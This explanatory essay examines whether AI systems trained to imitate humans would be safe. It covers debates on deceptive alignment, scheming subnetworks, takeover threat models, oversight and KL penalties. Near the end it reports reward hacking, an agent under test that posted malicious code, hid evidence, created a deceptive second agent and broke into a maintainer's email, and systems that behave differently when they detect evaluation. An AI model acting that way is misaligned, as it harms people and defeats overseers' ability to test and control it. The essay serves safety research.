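But years of good behavior are limited evidence of what someone would do at 100 times normal speed or alongside a million copies of themselves, because they have never worked under those conditions. And a model trained on web text learns from fraudsters as well as honest people. So the first premise is more plausible for a carefully chosen person doing familiar work than for people in general.

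### How close is close enough

Yudkowsky argued that the safety of an inexact imitator depends on what it means for the imitation to be "close". A machine would be fairly safe if developers knew that it behaved exactly like Christiano except with an IQ five points lower. If "close" means that a human judge can't tell the machine from a person, the machine could do anything the judge can't detect, such as hiding the transmitter. A small numerical difference between the machine's output and the person's isn't reassuring either, because changing one character in a program can disable a security check.

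Nobody knows how to train a machine to be slightly less clever but otherwise the same. Developers can train it to reduce its log loss, but rare disasters barely affect this measure. Suppose an imitator is perfect except that, at every step, it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous that the person would never do. This raises its log loss by about 0.000001, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. Yet over ten million steps, the imitator would almost certainly do something disastrous at least once.

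Most routes to a takeover would require many steps. If one needed 20 wrong actions in a row, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of completing it would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. Independent errors would therefore almost never add up to a takeover. The more serious danger is a single fault that makes many errors serve the same purpose, such as a goal that the person being imitated doesn't have.

The low accuracy of today's predictors is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself. A chess imitator that leaves its queen open to capture isn't pursuing a goal. But high accuracy is also weak evidence of safety, because a system could predict people well in millions of ordinary situations and still have a fault that appears only in unusual ones.

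*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". If so, an imitator could mispredict most of a person's chess moves and still be safe, as long as it behaved well wherever a failure would be catastrophic. This requires much less than a complete copy, but the situations that matter most may be missing from any record of human behaviour.

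### Whether imitators would arrive in time

Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to learn exact imitation would need to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain, and would already be superintelligent. This creates two problems. People could build less capable but still dangerous systems long before such a machine existed. Developers would also have to trust the superintelligence to imitate faithfully instead of inserting its own plans. If they knew how to ensure that, they might be able to make it safe without imitation.

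Christiano once suggested a way to use predictors that nobody trusts. Developers would train a large and varied collection of them, perhaps a million, in the hope that at least one would simply predict as well as it could. Where the predictors disagreed, a real person would do the task, and the developers would discard those that had predicted badly.

Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors would take a million times as much computation. He also argued that a bad predictor could give harmful messages such a small probability that exposing it might take 14 million tests, by his estimate, each requiring a day of a person's work. Christiano thought a small, fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. But he had grown pessimistic about a version that would reduce the computation by representing many predictors inside one model, and he agreed that even a tenfold slowdown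 would almost certainly doom the approach.

An approximate imitator might arrive much sooner. In a later online discussion, Michael Cohen argued that a system capable of taking over the world would also need a good model of people. It would have to anticipate how they might become suspicious and respond, and work out the consequences of many possible actions, whereas an imitator only has to predict what people do in the situations they actually face.

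Another participant replied that a system pursuing a goal can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the goal, while an imitator spends effort on habits, biases and stray memories that have nothing to do with safety or skill. The participant added that a system might be able to kill everyone without understanding people very well. Cohen accepted that in chess, learning from rewards takes much less intelligence and data than imitation does, and that in driving it takes somewhat less.

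The evidence from games supports the other participant, since machines could beat people at chess and Go long before they could predict their moves well. But with language, developers had models that wrote convincingly like people before they had systems that could carry out long projects. Approximate imitators of human writing therefore already exist, but exact imitators of people do not, and time may be short. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

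### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that perfect imitation was implausible, and said that his plan didn't depend on it. It relied instead on two kinds of checking:

- **Oversight.** A more capable system would examine a weaker one's actions and internal calculations for undesirable side effects, such as the transmitter in the Rubik's Cube program. The two systems might share part of a network, which would help the overseer understand what the weaker one was doing. Amplification would supply the more capable overseer.
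- **Worst-case reliability.** Developers would search for situations in which the system was especially likely to do something terrible. Alternatively, they would prove that it wouldn't, or understand its workings well enough to see why it wouldn't.

He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

With this checking in place, the imitation can be less accurate. Christiano's imitators could "mess up all over the place" as long as they weren't working toward something harmful. Falling short of the person would make them less useful, but not dangerous. Safety would then depend on detecting harmful goals rather than predicting people accurately, which may be just as hard.

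Yudkowsky also objected that combining trustworthy parts doesn't guarantee a trustworthy whole. A million well-meaning clerks, each carrying out one step of a calculation, could run a dangerous program that none of them understood. If the group used an advanced method for training neural networks, but each member had just learned algebra and worked for only a day, no member could tell whether the group was using it for good or ill.

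Christiano replied that systems become harmful because something in them searches for the wrong kind of result. He hoped to start with agents that don't search this way and combine them without introducing such a search. He agreed that the original problem would return if the group began searching for whatever would win its members' approval, because a powerful search could find ways to manipulate them. He thought experiments could show whether people can divide up difficult work without such a search. The mathematical experiments on amplification couldn't settle this because they didn't involve people.

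Researchers are still trying to build the overseer. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (July 2026) set out a plan to train an "oversight assistant" on a large collection of experiments with another model. The assistant would answer questions such as whether that model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or is trying to get a good score instead of solving the task.

Christiano has become less confident that current methods will be enough. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

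### Planning well for the wrong goal

A machine can often guess what someone will do in the next minute by recognising familiar patterns. But predicting the result of two weeks' research may require it to break the problem into parts, decide which ideas are worth pursuing and work through them, so it needs to be able to plan.

One natural way to predict a person's plans is to infer their goal and then plan toward it. This becomes dangerous if the machine is better at planning than at inferring goals. For example, a hospital manager might be good at cutting costs but never willing to put patients at risk. If saving money never conflicted with patient safety in the recorded decisions, a machine could predict them all by assuming that the manager only wants to save money. When a conflict did arise, the machine could produce an excellent plan for saving money that puts patients at risk.

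Imitation is dangerous when a predictor can plan effectively but gets the person's goal wrong. A perfect predictor would get the goal right, and a very weak one couldn't make an effective plan, but imitators are likely to fall between the two if exact prediction remains out of reach. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the network that best predicted a short-sighted person's moves was almost useless at inferring what the person wanted.

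The AI researcher David Krueger raised the related worry that imitators might learn to plan better than people do. "Achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would". Krueger suggested that neural networks may learn in sudden leaps, which they then refine. A network might learn to plan before it learns the shortcuts and limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in the meantime.

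Cohen replied that the records would immediately rule out a ruthless planner, because people don't take over the world to make sure they get what they want. The machine might still have a slightly wrong goal, but pursuing it in a human way would not be catastrophic. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. The argument works better against extreme planning than against the hospital example, where the wrong goal fits every recorded decision and pursuing it could do serious harm without threatening humanity.

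### A catastrophe would be a poor imitation

Cohen and Hutter begin their defence of imitation by noting that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had such control. A machine that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, so training it to be indistinguishable from people should push it strongly away from such behaviour.

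They then answer six arguments, which they take from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Krueger, the writer Gwern Branwen and a 2019 paper led by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Most of these describe how something inside an imitator could take control of its behaviour:

| Argument | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Part of it decides what to think about, and seeks control of the world to make better predictions | That part's choices have only ever affected a calculation, so it has no reason to model their effects on the outside world |
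| Cartesian demon | It considers that intelligent beings elsewhere may be producing its data, and repeats the harmful "mistakes" they would insert | The data have a simpler explanation that leaves out the beings |
| Simplicity of optimality | It learns to pursue a goal perfectly because that is simpler than pursuing it as a human would | Human behaviour is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to be sure of success |
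| Character destiny | It concludes that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story | A human author couldn't write a plan that would work in the real world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't either |
| Rational subroutine | It needs the ability to plan in order to imitate planners, and that ability leads it to seek control | Working out a plan as part of a prediction doesn't carry the plan out |
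| Deceptive alignment | Part of it has its own goal, predicts well during training to avoid being changed, and pursues the goal afterwards | Training would wear that part away, because it does nothing to improve the predictions |

Cohen and Hutter's answer to the last argument depends on how neural networks learn. Suppose one part of a network predicts the person and another, the schemer, decides whether to pass the prediction on. During training, the schemer always has to pass it on, or training will change the schemer. But a part that only ever passes predictions on is useless. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters toward better predictions, so training should gradually turn the schemer into something more useful.

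They accept that this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's design and is more complicated if the same parameters contribute to both the scheming and the prediction.

The defence assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people well, and the prediction gap calls that into question. But the errors researchers have measured don't look like attempts to gain control. Simulated pupils got too many answers right, simulated customers were too polite, and chess imitators blundered. This supports Cohen and Hutter's view, but not very strongly, because none of those systems had any opportunity to take over.

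Cohen and Hutter apply the defence only to systems trained to imitate. They think that systems trained to be as competent as possible at long-term goals pose a much greater risk, and that regulators should restrict those systems without placing heavy burdens on imitators.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands difficult decisions back to the person. It works as follows:

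1. The imitator starts with a list of possible descriptions of how the person chooses, each with a weight. Every time the person makes a choice, it gives more weight to the descriptions that predicted the choice well.
2. It takes seriously only the descriptions with enough weight. A number called α sets the cutoff, and a smaller α keeps more of them.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these descriptions gives, and chooses the action with that probability.
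4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. The remainder is the chance that it asks the person to choose instead.

Suppose the imitator of the pupil who forgets to carry is considering two descriptions:

| | 388 | 408 | Ask the pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 70% | 30% | |
| Second description | 40% | 60% | |
| What the imitator does | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If one description is exactly right and the imitator keeps it under consideration, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would, so it never does anything the person would never do. The chance that it ever drops the right description is at most α divided by that description's starting weight.

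The researchers tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible descriptions of the agent, and a client would leave if they became convinced that someone else was choosing. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of roughly 12,000 recommendations. No client left in any of the runs.

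They also proved that, if one of the descriptions is exactly right, the imitator asks less and less often as it learns. The average KL divergence per step from imitator to person approaches zero. This direction of the divergence matters most for safety because it heavily penalises anything the imitator does that the person wouldn't.

The guarantee is weaker for events that the person might cause. If the first description of the pupil is right, the final answer is 408 in 39% of attempts, compared with 30% when the pupil works alone. The imitator writes 408 in 30% of attempts, and the pupil writes it in another 9% when asked. Such differences can build up over many decisions. The researchers proved that an event stays unlikely if it would have been unlikely enough with the person in charge. But with the settings of the travel example, their limit is informative only for events with an extremely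 small probability.

The researchers admit that in many settings the list won't include an exact description of the person. They hope that a close enough description would also work.

Asking for help could also cancel out the advantage of speed. If a copy of the travel agent worked 100 times as fast as the real one and referred 4% of its decisions to the agent, it would produce four questions in the time the agent took to answer one, and a thousand copies would produce 4,000.

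### Choosing whom to predict

Developers could take a model that has learned to predict all kinds of text and give it a situation in which a trustworthy person would be writing, instead of training a machine to imitate one person. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model. They also think a model is more likely to adopt prediction faithfully than other goals because prediction is such a simple objective.

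One proposal is to think of a language model as predicting what a camera will show. The camera is the process that collects text from the world and turns it into training data. A prompt describes what the camera has already seen. For example, developers could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report the researcher writes a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered.

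The model has only text to work from, and developers can't directly specify who wrote it. A report that seems to come from a brilliant human might be more likely to come from an AI, perhaps one with harmful aims. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to a harmful AI having written such a report, and that the AI is 1,000 times as likely as a human to make the discovery in question. Once the prompt mentions the discovery, that probability should rise to about 91%. The model might then predict what the harmful AI would write.

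This problem gets worse as developers ask for more superhuman work, which is one reason to limit the proposal to *slightly* superhuman work. Hubinger and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt's details carefully so that the model predicts humans. This requires a good model of people but not an exact copy of any one person, because a report by any competent and honest researcher would do.

### How far the systems of 2026 are imitators

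A base model, trained only to predict text, imitates a very mixed group of people. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, whether or not a person would have given them. The score might come from people's ratings, a model of those ratings or an automatic test.

Many developers have added a KL penalty, like the one that kept the Diplomacy program close to human play, to limit how far this second stage can move a model from where the first stage left it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training has the same kind of target, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The trained model is still making a kind of prediction, as if it had learned that the text it has to predict scores well.

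How much the model still imitates after training depends on the size of the rewards. With a penalty weight of 1, an answer that had a one-in-a-million probability rises to 99.8% if its reward is 20 higher than that of every other answer, so the reward almost completely outweighs the original prediction. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether "predictor" was still the best description of a model trained on human ratings.

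KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model from the original. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) reported that reward rose roughly with the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much divergence. Hu and colleagues' comparison suggests that assistant training also makes models less like people, since it made them worse at predicting groups whose opinions were evenly divided.

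Staying close to an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the person it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why a KL penalty may fail to control a very capable system:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.
2. It should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, and "from now on, get as much reward as possible" is simple.
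3. A system trained for reward can therefore wait until something new happens and then switch to that behaviour, at the cost of a small penalty.

If the imitator gives such a switch a probability of one in a thousand, a system that always switches incurs a total penalty of at most 6.9 nats, however long it continues afterwards. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

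They found some evidence of the effect by fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model exploited the original model's tendency to assign some probability to simple behaviour, and they describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose measuring closeness to an imitator that asks for help when unsure. They couldn't test this because the exact method requires too much computation.

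Researchers have long known that training for a score can produce unwanted behaviour. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that put collecting rewards ahead of other measures of success. Christiano, who helped to develop training on human ratings, gave a much more serious warning in the November 2026 lectures. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said this training rewards AI for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading.

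Christiano's example was an agent running Anthropic's model Claude, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing. To complete its assigned challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When a person got in the way, it hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. It also broke into the email of the person who maintained the code.

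People also use fake accounts and break into email, so these tactics don't show whether the agent learned them from human text or from pursuing a score. But most programmers given the same challenge wouldn't use them, so the agent was a poor imitation of the kind of person its developers would have wanted it to copy. Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitators therefore offers little reassurance about systems trained this way.

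Measuring how closely such systems follow human behaviour is also becoming harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A system could then behave like a careful person in every test and differently elsewhere.
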